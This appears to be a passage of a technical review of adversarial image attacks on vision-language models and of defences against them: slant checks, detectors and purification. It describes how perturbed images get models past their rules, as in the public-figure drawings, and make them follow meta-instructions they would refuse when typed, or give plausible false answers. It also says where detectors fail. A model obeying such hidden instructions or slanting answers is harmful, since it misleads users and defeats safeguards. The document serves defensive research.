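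The same thing happens to rules about what a model may draw. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to draw any of ten public figures smoking a cigar by a pool. After the team perturbed their photographs towards computer-generated faces, the model still applied its rule but no longer recognised the faces, so it accepted 86% of the requests. In a sample of the results, most pictures still showed the real person.

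Refusing a broad class of requests can block a false answer, but not reliably. When the team perturbed a screenshot of one news article towards a picture of Musk, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided a false answer by refusing to identify the person. With a second article, whose headline named its actual subject, both models wrongly identified the person as Musk in every attempt.

A safety-trained model has even fewer cues to refuse when the answer is slanted, since the user asks an innocent question and the reply contains nothing forbidden. A model may also refuse a typed instruction but follow it when an image carries it, as with the failures to follow typed instructions described earlier. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 refused a typed instruction to talk like a fictional character but complied when an image perturbation carried the equivalent instruction.

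### Relevance and fluency

Another common check is whether an answer fits the question. It works very well against jailbreak images but hardly at all against images that slant answers. The table gives ChatGPT's relevance judgements for each model, along with the results of a second check, in which Zhang and colleagues asked the attacked model whether the image's label described the picture.

| Check | Model | Clean image | Slant and other meta-instructions | Jailbreak image |
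|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT judges the answer relevant | MiniGPT-4 | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| | LLaVA | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| | InstructBLIP | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| The attacked model accepts the label | MiniGPT-4 | 69% | 67% | 10% |
| | LLaVA | 100% | 96% | 30% |
| | InstructBLIP | 93% | 83% | 0% |

A filter that blocked every answer ChatGPT judged irrelevant would have stopped all the jailbreak answers, but only 2% to 4% of the answers to images carrying meta-instructions. It would also have blocked up to 2% of the answers to clean images. The label question does slightly better on InstructBLIP, but MiniGPT-4 rejected the correct label for almost a third of the clean images.

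The attack produces relevant answers because its search targets answers to questions about the picture. Even false answers can pass a relevance check if they are plausible. For example, "Yes, this is generally safe to take" is a relevant reply to a question about a medicine box, whichever medicine it contains.

Fluency checks fail for a similar reason. A defender can detect the odd wording that text attacks leave by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. But an altered image leaves the user's question unchanged, and the answer is also in normal prose because the attacker needs it to be.

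### How much a single slanted answer reveals

Even when an answer looks acceptable, a defender might treat its slant as a clue that the image was altered, but the clue is weak if clean images sometimes produce the same slant. In the results reported earlier, for example, MiniGPT-4's answers were positive 18% of the time on clean images and 44% of the time on altered ones.

By Bayes' rule, a positive answer multiplies the odds that the image is altered by the ratio of those two rates, 0.44/0.18, or about 2.4. Suppose that one image in 1,000 carries this attack. Then after one positive answer the odds are

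$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{0.44}{0.18}\approx 0.00245$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.24%. The answer has more than doubled the suspicion, but 99.76% of the images that draw such an answer are still clean. An answer that isn't positive counts the other way and multiplies the odds by 0.56/0.82, or about 0.68.

More questions give more evidence. Say the defender puts $n$ different questions about the image to the model, counts the positive answers, and flags the image if there are too many. The defender accepts a 5% chance of flagging a clean image and wants a 90% chance of flagging an altered one. With a clean rate of $p_0$ and an attacked rate of $p_1$, the usual approximation for the number of answers needed is

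$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 90%. For 18% and 44% the formula gives 24 answers. An exact calculation agrees closely: flagging an image when at least 8 of 24 answers are positive catches 89.7% of altered images and wrongly flags 5.3% of clean ones.

The number of answers needed to detect an attack rises steeply as the attack gets weaker. Zhang and colleagues limited the total change to the image to an $L_2$ norm of 6 because earlier work had found such changes less noticeable. Under this limit, 25% of answers were positive, and telling 25% from 18% takes about 290 answers. An attacker who only wants to shift many readers' opinions slightly can therefore be very hard to detect this way.

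Even these numbers favour the defender, because the calculation treats the clean rate as known. If that rate were 8%, the researchers' other figure, 35 answers would be enough to detect the weaker attack. Most defenders don't have the clean original, but one who did and had to measure both rates would need about 53 answers for each version of the image to detect the stronger attack, and about 590 for each to detect the weaker one.

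The calculation also wrongly assumes that answers about the same picture are independent. The 18% is an average over 15 pictures, but a photograph of a birthday party will draw more cheerful answers than one of a car park, so 8 positive answers out of 24 might only mean that the picture is cheerful. Suppose such differences give answers about the same picture a correlation of 0.1, a value chosen for illustration. Then $m$ answers are equivalent to only $m/(1+0.1(m-1))$ independent ones, which is less than 10 however many questions the defender asks. Any positive correlation sets a similar limit, and repeating one question in different words makes the problem worse.

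Someone who asks a chatbot two questions about a chart will never collect this much evidence. The chatbot's operator might, if the same image circulates widely and hundreds of people ask about it. But those people choose their own questions, and a question like "Why is this such a good buy?" invites a positive answer whether or not the image has been perturbed.

Biases that hardly ever appear in answers to clean images are much easier to detect. ChatGPT classified 45% of MiniGPT-4's answers as Republican-biased when the images carried an instruction to answer that way, and the published rate for clean images is 0.00. Since the researchers rounded to two decimals, the true rate for clean images in their test was below 0.5%, so one such answer multiplies the odds of an attack by at least 90. If we again assume that one image in 1,000 is an attack, that answer raises the probability to at least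 8%.

However, the test pictures came from general photo collections, and few everyday photographs prompt political remarks. Pictures of rallies or politicians probably would prompt some. If 5% of the answers about such pictures had a Republican slant even when the pictures were clean, one slanted answer would multiply the odds that a picture had been altered by only 9, and the probability would stay below 1%. Slant is therefore least useful for detecting changes to political pictures, which an attacker has the most reason to alter.

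### No agreed neutral answer

To decide which answers are slanted, a defender needs some idea of what an unslanted answer would be. Unaltered models differ too much from each other to provide that baseline. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 84% of LLaVA's answers about clean images were neutral in tone, compared with 66% for MiniGPT-4 and 63% for InstructBLIP. A defender who took LLaVA's rate as normal would wrongly suspect that someone had tampered with InstructBLIP's images.

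A defender can measure the baseline for only one model, but must measure it again whenever that model changes. Even an up-to-date baseline only describes how the model usually answers, which may include the learned biases discussed earlier. It doesn't show how the model should describe a particular picture.

Contested subjects may have no neutral wording against which to measure bias. The researchers caption one of their examples "Terrorists or freedom fighters?". Each term favours one side, and people who disagree about the conflict will also disagree about which term is slanted. Product reviews raise a milder version of the problem, since a favourable answer is appropriate when the product is good.

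An attacker can also aim for neutrality, one of the twelve aims the researchers tested. Attacks with this aim raised the share of neutral answers from 63% to 83% on InstructBLIP but had little effect on the other two models. Such an attack would help someone who wanted to make a chemical spill in a picture sound unremarkable, and the answers would pass a check that rewards neutrality.

The classifiers that measure slant add their own errors. For sentiment, the researchers used a model trained on about 124 million tweets. VLM answers are a different kind of text, and a separate classifier rated between 94% and 99% of the clean ones as formal. For political slant, the researchers relied on ChatGPT, so answers were measured against what ChatGPT treats as unbiased. They also checked the slanted answers that ChatGPT had written for the search, and accepted a set if at least 80% of it passed. When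 one of these answers fails, either ChatGPT's writing or the classifier may be at fault.

Random classifier errors make the two rates harder to tell apart. Suppose the true shares of positive answers were 18% and 44%, and a classifier misjudged 10% of positive answers and 10% of the rest. The measured shares would be 24.4% and 45.2%, which shrinks the gap from 26 to about 21 percentage points. The defender would then need 42 answers instead of 24. For the weaker attack, the number would rise from about 290 to about 530. The published rates already include any errors made by the researchers' own classifier, so this example shows the effect of using a less accurate classifier and does not correct their figures.

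When a slant is rare, false alarms matter most. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of unbiased answers as politically biased loses most of the advantage described above, because these false alarms far outnumber the answers that come from real attacks.

### What a reader might notice

The remaining check is the person who reads the answer, but there is reason to expect slanted text to influence some readers. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that reported that opinionated AI text affected people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) studied people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model, and a 2025 study looked at biased autocomplete suggestions and attitudes on societal issues.

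In both studies the AI helped people write, whereas someone using a VLM may just ask about a picture and read the reply. Writers who accept a suggestion adopt it as their own words, which may make it more persuasive than an answer they only read. But someone who asks whether to buy a stock wants an opinion and may be ready to follow it. The studies make influence plausible but don't estimate how much an altered image would change anyone's mind.

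Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people would find the answers plausible and persuasive, or whether a negative slant would convince more people than a positive one. The relevance scores don't settle this because ChatGPT assigned them, and a person might accept an answer that ChatGPT rejected or become suspicious of one that it accepted. There is clearer evidence that somebody wants to produce such text. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Recorded Future on an operation that used generative AI to rewrite real news articles with explicit instructions to take a political position.

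Readers have a better chance of catching plausible false answers, because they can compare the answer with the image, for example by checking whether the box says Roaccutane. One clear contradiction shows that the answer is wrong, without 24 questions or an agreed idea of neutrality. It doesn't show that anyone altered the image, since VLMs also make ordinary mistakes, but a user about to take a medicine needs to know about the error whatever its cause.

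The comparison works best when the model names what it perceives, as Grok did in its longer answer about Tylenol. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues suggest encouraging models to state their reasoning for this purpose. An application could also require the model to name the object before giving advice about it.

Comparing the answer with the picture protects only users who can judge the picture for themselves. Most people can tell Donald Trump from Elon Musk, but someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible usually asks because they can't identify it, and "this is an oyster mushroom" would only reassure them. A reader also can't tell whether a historical photograph is genuine by looking at it more closely. An automatic comparison is similarly limited because it needs a source of information about the image that the perturbation hasn't also affected.

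## Detecting an altered image

A detector that inspects the image looks for traces of alteration, either in the pixels or in the way a model processes them. It does not have to judge whether an answer is slanted, so a cheerful answer about an ordinary birthday photograph does not trigger it. Each detector described here reduces an image to a score and flags the image when the score crosses a threshold. Its usefulness depends on how far apart the scores of clean and altered images are, and on which attacks its developers tested. Many tested only images that make a model produce harmful text.

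### Comparing an image with edited copies

Compressing a photograph or flipping it left to right barely changes what it shows, so its embedding should not change much either. A perturbation is more fragile. The attacker tuned it to exact pixel values, and an edit that shifts those values may undo part of its effect and move the embedding a long way. Zhang and colleagues tried this as a defence against their own meta-instructions, with all twelve aims. They made edited copies of each image in six ways and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the copy:

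$$s_a(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot f(a(x))}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(a(x))\|}$$

Here $f$ is the VLM's image encoder and $a$ is the edit. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

On MiniGPT-4, the similarity averaged 0.860 for clean images and 0.605 for altered ones. On InstructBLIP, the averages were 0.496 and 0.310. On LLaVA, they were 0.452 and 0.396, and the individual scores for clean and altered images overlapped so much that the researchers doubt the defence works on this model.

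To set a threshold, a defender measures clean images and picks a value that few of them fall below. With JPEG compression on MiniGPT-4, clean images averaged 0.880 with a standard deviation of 0.079. If the scores follow a normal curve, 5% of clean images fall below

$$t=0.880-1.645\times0.079\approx0.750$$

which sets the false-positive rate, the share of clean images wrongly flagged, at 5%. Altered images averaged 0.555 with a standard deviation of 0.114. The threshold lies 1.71 standard deviations above that average, so about 96% of altered images fall below it. This share is the detector's recall.

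The same steps fail on LLaVA. Clean images averaged 0.417 after compression with a standard deviation of 0.177, which puts the threshold at 0.126. Altered images averaged 0.390 with a standard deviation of 0.129, so only 2% of them fall below the threshold, fewer than would be caught by flagging 5% of all images at random. Moving the threshold up to the midpoint between the two averages would catch 54% of altered images but also flag 47% of clean ones. The method fails because even a harmless edit changes LLaVA's embeddings of clean images a great deal, and by amounts that vary widely between images.

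Repeating the calculation for each edit gives these estimates of recall at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Edit | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 96% | 2% | over 99% |
| Blur | 4% | 23% | over 99% |
| Random shift, rotation or rescaling | 73% | 5% | 19% |
| Colour change | 71% | 13% | over 99% |
| Horizontal flip | 99% | under 1% | 92% |
| Change of perspective | 73% | 7% | under 1% |

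These figures are rough because the study used only 15 pictures and similarities cannot exceed 1, so the normal curve is an approximation. The differences between edits are still too large to ignore. Blur is nearly useless on MiniGPT-4 but among the best edits on InstructBLIP, so averaging all six edits dilutes the effect of the useful ones. On LLaVA, colour changes moved clean images more than altered ones. Thresholds do not carry over between models either. MiniGPT-4's threshold of 0.750 would flag nearly every clean image on InstructBLIP.

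The method needs access to the image encoder and must run it one extra time for each copy. Zhang and colleagues call their defence experiments preliminary. They tested this method on slant and other meta-instructions, but not on images that cause false answers. VALD, the defence by Kadvil and colleagues, checks embedding stability in its first stage.

### Frequencies and masked copies

*DE-FIVE* reports much better results on LLaVA-1.6, a later version, by combining two scores.

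The first score needs only the picture. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, to high ones, which carry edges and grain. A perturbation can change the balance between them. If $M(u,v)$ is the strength of the pattern at frequency $(u,v)$, the detector computes

$$H_{HL}=\frac{\sum_{\text{high}}M(u,v)^2}{\sum_{\text{low}}M(u,v)^2+\epsilon},\qquad H_{sur}=\sum_{u,v}q(u,v)\log q(u,v)$$

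where $q$ is $M$ divided by its total and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $H_{HL}$ compares the energy in high frequencies with the energy in low ones. $H_{sur}$ is close to zero when the strength spreads over many frequencies and strongly negative when a few dominate. The frequency score is the average of the two.

The second score needs the image encoder. The detector hides a random 99% of the image, embeds what is left, and repeats this with 50 different masks. It then combines the results and subtracts the embedding of the full image, which gives a vector for how the embedding shifts when most of the image is hidden. The score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the average of such vectors from 32 known attack images. It therefore measures whether the embedding moves in the same direction as those of known attacks, while the stability test above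 measures only how far it moves. That may be why this score works on a LLaVA model, although the two studies used different versions and different pictures.

The final score is a weighted sum of the frequency and embedding scores. The team reports results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Against meta-instructions, the combined detector reached 95.4% on LLaVA-1.6 and 94.9% on Phi-3, a small open VLM from Microsoft. On LLaVA-1.6, the frequency score alone, which can be computed without access to the model, reached 86.5%. The embedding score alone reached 92.2%, or 94.7% with 64 known attacks as references.

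If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95% corresponds to catching only about 75% of altered images at a 5% false-positive rate, and half of them at 1%. The test included 300 altered images but only 25 clean ones, which is too few to confirm either rate, because a single false alarm among 25 is already 4%.

The team also chose the weights by their results, giving the frequency score a weight of 0.2 for meta-instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. This matters little for a defender who does not know which attack is coming, since the jailbreak weight still gave 95.0% on meta-instructions. The dependence on known attacks is a bigger worry, and the experiments do not include a run with references from one kind of attack and test images from the other. They also do not include images that a website has recompressed, although recompression alters the same frequencies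 the detector measures.

### Jailbreak detectors tested on slant

Most detectors have not been tested on both jailbreak images and meta-instruction images with the same models. The same study did this for five existing detectors.

GradSafe checks the model's gradients for a pattern typical of unsafe requests. JailGuard compares the answers the model gives to several altered copies of the input. MirrorCheck compares the embedding of an image with that of a denoised copy. The fourth detector uses perplexity, the measure described earlier of how improbable a text is.

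The fifth comes from Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, and learns from unlabelled inputs that a deployed model has received. It takes the model's hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes internally as it processes an input, and finds the directions $v_j$ along which they vary most. Each input $i$ with hidden state $f_i$ gets the score

$$\kappa_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j\,\langle f_i-\mu,\,v_j\rangle^2$$

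where $\mu$ is the average state and $\lambda_j$ measures how much variation lies along direction $j$. If attacks are rare and unusual, they lie far out along these directions and score high. The method treats high scorers as probable attacks and trains a small classifier on those provisional labels.

The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6, meta-instructions | LLaVA-1.6, jailbreaks | Phi-3, meta-instructions | Phi-3, jailbreaks |
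|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 65.2 | 91.1 | 63.6 | 82.8 |
| JailGuard | 66.6 | 88.5 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| MirrorCheck | 71.8 | 83.3 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Perplexity | 79.7 | 69.3 | 87.9 | 94.4 |
| VLMGuard | 92.9 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 95.7 |
| *DE-FIVE* | 95.4 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 96.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, GradSafe scores 91.1% on jailbreaks but 65.2% on meta-instructions. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, it would catch about 60% of jailbreaks and about 14% of meta-instruction attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The meta-instructions in this test include changes of language and formality, but scores are also low without them. GradSafe and JailGuard score between 60.7% and 68.2% on political slant, spam and sentiment. A good score on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch slant.

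Perplexity did better than expected, given how fluent slanted answers are. On LLaVA-1.6 it reached 92% for spam and for sentiment, but only 62% for formality. A promotional sentence added to an answer about a photograph may be improbable even when it is good English. This simple check is worth re-examining for promotions, though its average does not show how much its performance varies between types of slant.

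VLMGuard does well in both columns because its scoring formula does not refer to harm, even though Fang and colleagues define a malicious prompt as one intended to induce unsafe behaviour. The method learns whatever distinguishes a minority of inputs from the rest, so it can learn to recognise slant attacks if the unlabelled inputs contain enough of them. These results do not show that a version trained only on jailbreaks would recognise slant.

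A detector trained on jailbreaks may not catch slant attacks, in which an altered image biases the answer to an innocent question. *VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on CLIP embeddings of the user's text and image, using 22,400 jailbreak inputs and 22,000 ordinary ones. The classifier misses fewer than 2.2% of attacks from collections it was not trained on. The team also measured the distances between groups of inputs in these embeddings. Image jailbreaks were 0.866 from ordinary inputs and text jailbreaks were 0.906, but the two kinds of jailbreak were farther from each other, at 1.000. Attacks evidently do not share one signature, even when they all aim to produce harmful text. In a slant attack, the user's text also contains no trace of the attack, so the classifier would have to detect it from the image.

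### A single direction in the hidden states

The doubt about jailbreak training applies with particular force to NEARSIDE, a very fast detector from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*. The team starts with pairs of inputs, one with a clean image and one with an altered image. For each input it records the hidden state at the last token in the last layer of the language model, just before the answer begins. The average difference within the pairs is the "attacking direction":

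$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(E^{i}_{adv}-E^{i}_{clean}\right)$$

To check a new input, the detector projects the input's hidden state onto $D$ and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average projection over all the training inputs, both clean and altered. The model doesn't have to write an answer, and a check on LLaVA takes 0.14 seconds.

Huang and colleagues tested this on images that jailbreak LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, with 500 pairs for training and three test sets of 500 for each model. Average accuracy was 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. On one LLaVA test set, with requests from a different collection, the detector caught only 43% of altered images because its threshold was in the wrong place. The direction still separated the images, and a threshold chosen after seeing those results would have caught 87.6%. Judging by the reported F1 scores, which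 combine recall with the share of flagged images that are really altered, that threshold would also have raised the false-positive rate from about 1% to about 7%.

It is less certain what the direction $D$ represents. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if two automatic judges rated the answer to the clean image harmless and the answer to the altered image harmful. In every training pair, the altered image is therefore also the one that leads to a harmful answer, so $D$ mixes alteration with harm. If $D$ mostly reflects harm, it will miss an image altered to slant an answer about a stock chart, because that answer contains no harmful text. The filter also discarded altered images that drew harmless answers, which would have helped to separate the two.

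The experiments include no slant attacks or plausible false answers, and the researchers describe the detector as intended for the kind of attack they examined. A defender could use the same formula to compute a direction from clean images and slant-carrying ones, but might need a separate direction for each slant, and would need the model's weights. Huang and colleagues did, however, transfer a direction from one model to another with a linear map, with some loss of accuracy. On LLaVA, a direction taken from MiniGPT-4 gave accuracies between 64% and 75%.

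### Attention on an irrelevant question

Two other detectors come from work on images that make a model answer incorrectly, which is closer to the case of a plausible false answer. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) asks the model a question unrelated to the user's, such as "Is there a clock?" It ignores the answer and records the model's attention, which is the weight each part of the image receives when the model computes the first word of its reply.

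In the main test model, a version of InstructBLIP, the image enters the language model as 32 vectors. The language model has 32 layers, so there are 1,024 attention values, one for each vector in each layer. On clean images these values form a regular pattern, especially for yes-or-no questions. On altered images, a few vectors receive clearly more or less attention than usual. A simple classifier learns the difference from 5,000 clean photographs and an altered copy of each. Even a crude rule that used only two of the values caught 90% of altered images, though it also flagged about 15% of clean ones.

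The altered copies came from projected gradient descent at 8/255, aimed at making the model's output wrong in any way. The classifier detected 96.5% of new images made this way, 97.8% of images from a different search method, and all the images whose perturbation moved the encoder's output away from the original. Recall was lower for fainter perturbations, at 82.8% for 4/255 and 38.2% for 2/255.

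Zhang, Xie and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 10% in some tests and 1% in others. They attribute the higher rate to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, but this cannot be right as it stands, because a false-positive rate depends only on clean images. The source of the images seems to matter more. With one question and the main test model, the classifier flagged about 10% of clean images in every test on ImageNet, a photo collection not used in its training, even when the training and test attacks were the same. On COCO, its training collection, it flagged about 1% in every test but one. In that test the rate was also about 10%, which the source of the images cannot explain.

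If one image in 1,000 is altered, as assumed earlier, about one in 11 of the images flagged by a detector with the usual COCO rates would be altered, and about one in 108 with the ImageNet rates. A defender therefore has to measure false alarms on the pictures that users send. Asking three irrelevant questions and flagging an image only when all three raise an alarm reduced the false-alarm rate on ImageNet to 5.7%, but it also reduced recall from 93.8% to 90.3%.

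The most useful test for operators of commercial models used 200 images from Attack-Bard, an earlier attack that made ChatGPT and Google's Bard describe pictures wrongly. The attackers had not designed these images to fool InstructBLIP, but the detector, run on four versions of that model, caught 98% to 100% of them and wrongly flagged 4% to 11% of the originals. The detector needs separate training for each model and access to attention values, which closed models do not provide. An operator might therefore run an open model beside a closed one only to detect altered images.

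None of the tests used meta-instructions. A slant attack leaves the model able to describe the picture, so it may disturb attention less than an attack that causes wrong answers, or disturb it differently.

### Response profiles

The newest of these detectors, described in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), uses a CLIP model to measure how well an image matches each of 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The 70 similarities, obtained without asking a model any questions, form the image's response profile.

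An attack that makes CLIP mistake a ship for something else may leave the profile inconsistent, with a strong match for one prompt and weak matches for closely related ones. The detector links each prompt to its nearest neighbours in meaning and computes

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the image's similarity to prompt $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is above zero only for linked prompts. A high value means that related prompts disagree. Other features describe how the matches spread over the seven categories, how far they depart from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image undergoes a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. A small neural network turns all 43 features into one score.

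Detectors trained and tested on the same attack achieved an AUROC of 91% to nearly 100% across three image collections, three CLIP-style models and five attacks. A detector trained on only one of the attacks still achieved 90% to nearly 100% on the other four. AUROC fell to between 77% and 86% when the attacker also optimised against the detector.

The researchers also removed groups of features to see which ones mattered, using one attack on one collection. At a 5% false-positive rate, the category features alone caught 74% of altered images. Adding the features that compare the image with slightly edited copies raised this to 88%, the largest gain from any single group, and the full set caught 93%. Zhang and colleagues found this comparison unreliable on LLaVA, but here it is valuable as one input among several. It also raises the time per check from 13 to about 30 milliseconds, because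 the encoder has to process four versions of each image.

These experiments differ greatly from a test on a VLM that writes answers. The attacks changed which label CLIP gave a picture, and CLIP does not write answers, so the experiments did not include slanted ones. One of the image collections, CIFAR-10, also consists of images only 32 pixels wide.

They also do not show how the detector would handle false answers like the one about the acne medicine. An attack that only has to produce a wrong label can push the embedding anywhere, including into regions that contain no ordinary photographs. The attack on the medicine box pushed the embedding towards that of a real picture of a supplement. The closer the embedding gets, the more the response profile should resemble that of an ordinary supplement box. Then only the comparison with edited copies might still reveal the alteration.

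## Cleaning the image and training the encoder to resist

A detector flags images, some of them clean, and its operator must decide what to do with each. A defender can avoid that decision by treating every image alike, using purification or adversarial training. Purification processes an image to remove a perturbation while keeping the content. Adversarial training exposes a model to perturbed images during training so that perturbations affect it less. In a VLM, researchers usually train the image encoder this way. Neither defence requires identifying the altered images. Because both apply to every image, they also change the answers to clean ones, which is a drawback for every user.

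### Compression, noise and diffusion

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mix of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern. The fine patterns are rounded most heavily because people barely notice them, and many end up at zero. A perturbation made of tiny pixel-by-pixel changes consists largely of fine patterns, so the rounding deletes some of it and distorts the rest. The rounding damages fine texture and small lettering in the same way.

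Adding Gaussian noise means adding a random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to every colour value in the image. The defender hopes that this disrupts the perturbation, without removing it, and leaves large shapes readable. The noise also adds visible grain, which hides faint detail.

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, a generative model that makes pictures by removing noise a little at a time. DiffPure first mixes the incoming image $x'$ with Gaussian noise $\eta$:

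$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. With enough noise the perturbation drowns, and the model fills the gaps with whatever it has learned to expect in such a picture. With too much, real details drown as well and the model invents replacements. A blurred word on a medicine box could come back as a different word, so the cleaning can itself cause a plausible false answer.

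Zhang and colleagues tested all three methods on MiniGPT-4 with images that carried their sentiment meta-instructions. Each cell is the share of answers that met the attacker's aim.

| Image and processing | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unprocessed | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| Altered, unprocessed | 44% | 33% | 70% |
| Altered, JPEG | 23% | 10% | 63% |
| Altered, Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 64% |
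| Altered, DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 72% |

JPEG compression and DiffPure both bring the share of positive answers most of the way back to the clean rate. This is an especially good result for JPEG, because any web server can apply it with almost no computation.

The paper's text and table conflict on Gaussian noise. The text describes the results for noise as similar to those for JPEG and concludes that all three methods block the attack. According to the table, however, noise did not protect MiniGPT-4 from slant at all. Positive answers were at 66% with noise, compared with 44% without any defence, and negative answers were almost unchanged at 32%. A misprint in the 66% figure would therefore not fully explain the conflict.

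After JPEG compression, 23% of answers are positive, 5 percentage points above the clean rate of 18%. By the formula used earlier for counting positive answers, detecting a difference this small takes about 550 answers, so it could be chance or a weak slant that survives compression. If the clean rate is instead 8%, the other figure in the paper, JPEG leaves 15 points of slant and the defence looks much worse. Negative answers fell to 10% with JPEG, below the clean rate of 16%, so compression itself may change the tone of the answers. The table has no row for clean images after processing, which is needed to check this.

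The test covers one model and one type of slant, and the attackers had not designed their images to get past these defences. A later section covers whether the results hold when they do.

### What cleaning costs

DiffPure works on images like those its diffusion model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues note that using it on other kinds of images would require retraining the model. A stock chart, the standard example of a slant attack, is unlike the photographs in the usual training sets.

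In *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), the group behind the PIP detector, tested DiffPure on ordinary photographs, where it should do best. On questions about ImageNet pictures, a VLM scored 81.5% on clean images and 23.8% on images altered to cause wrong answers. With DiffPure, it scored 62.3% and 59.9%, respectively. The perturbation made little difference after cleaning, but the score on clean images fell by 19 points.

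Those four numbers show when it pays to clean everything. If a share $s$ of the incoming images is altered, DiffPure raises average accuracy only when

$$36.1\,s>19.2\,(1-s)$$

which means that more than about 35% of the images must be attacks. Few services face anything like that. Average accuracy isn't the only concern, since an error that an attacker picked may do more harm than a random one. Still, the calculation is a strong reason to keep DiffPure for images that something else has already made suspicious.

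In another test by the same team, a VLM took 48 to 58 times as long to answer with DiffPure as without it. DiffPure also produces images of a fixed size, so it is poorly suited to newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which accept images at many resolutions.

### Noise with a direction

F3, the team's own method, also adds noise, but it calculates whether to raise or lower each colour value. It relies on the attention that PIP uses, which an attack on the answer disturbs. Restoring that attention might repair the answer, but the defender has no clean copy of the image to show what the attention should look like.

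The team found a substitute. When they added random noise to an altered image, the model still answered wrongly, but its attention moved closer to the clean pattern. F3 therefore makes a noisy copy, records the attention $A$ for both versions, and calculates how to change the image so that its attention approaches that of the copy:

$$g=\nabla_{x'}\left\|A(x')-A(x'+\eta)\right\|_2,\qquad x^{p}=x'-\beta\,w\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

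Here $g$ is the gradient for each colour value, $\beta$ is the largest change F3 may make, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that F3 computes from $g$. The cleaned image $x^p$ looks noisier than the input image.

The main test used 1,000 questions about photographs and a version of InstructBLIP. The VQA score, which measures agreement with people's answers on a scale up to 100, was 76 for clean images and 25 for altered ones. Plain random noise raised the score for altered images to 31 at best. F3 with $\beta$ at 32/255 raised it to 55 but lowered the score for clean images to 63. A gentler setting of 8/255 lowered the score for clean images only to 68, but raised the score for altered ones only to 36.

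The noisy copy was a good enough guide. A simpler version of F3 scored 45.9 when guided by the clean image's true attention, which is available only in a laboratory, and 46.2 when guided by the noisy copy. The method is therefore probably limited by the link between attention and answers rather than by the estimate of the clean pattern.

F3 makes answering about four times slower, a much smaller slowdown than DiffPure's. On the ImageNet questions, it also lost less accuracy on clean images, scoring 72.8% to DiffPure's 62.3%, and did better on altered ones, scoring 65.1%. By the same calculation as before, cleaning every image with F3 is worthwhile once about 17% of them are attacks. Results on newer models are weaker. After a stronger attack, F3 raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 17 to 55, compared with 76 on clean images, but raised Qwen2.5-VL's only from 23 to 48, compared with 80 on clean images.

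All of these attacks aimed to produce a wrong answer, no matter which one. If biasing an answer barely disturbs the model's attention, F3 would have nothing to repair. The same doubt applies to PIP. F3 also needs the model's weights.

### When plain noise works

Adding random noise to images failed as a defense on MiniGPT-4 and helped little on InstructBLIP, but it worked much better on LLaVA in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* by Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026). They added Gaussian or uniform noise before LLaVA processed the images. Under attacks that had reduced LLaVA's captioning and question-answering scores almost to zero, the noise raised them to about the level of models with specially trained encoders. Scores on clean images hardly changed.

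Malik and colleagues explain this by the stability of the embeddings. Noise barely moves the embedding of a clean photograph, because the encoder saw many similar pictures in training. An attack pushes the embedding into an unusual region where small changes to the image have large effects, so noise moves it a long way, generally back toward the clean image's embedding. As they increased the noise, the cosine similarity between the altered image's features and the clean image's rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Detectors exploit the same instability when they compare an image with edited copies.

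Several differences could account for the conflicting results. The F3 team's main attack had no fixed limit on how much it changed the image, while Malik and colleagues set one. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both connect the encoder to the language model with a part taken from an older model, BLIP-2, while LLaVA uses a simpler connector. The strength of the noise matters too. No experiment here separates these causes, so a defender has to test noise on their own model before relying on it. Malik and colleagues also measured wrong answers rather than slant, and the only test of slant was on MiniGPT-4, where noise failed.

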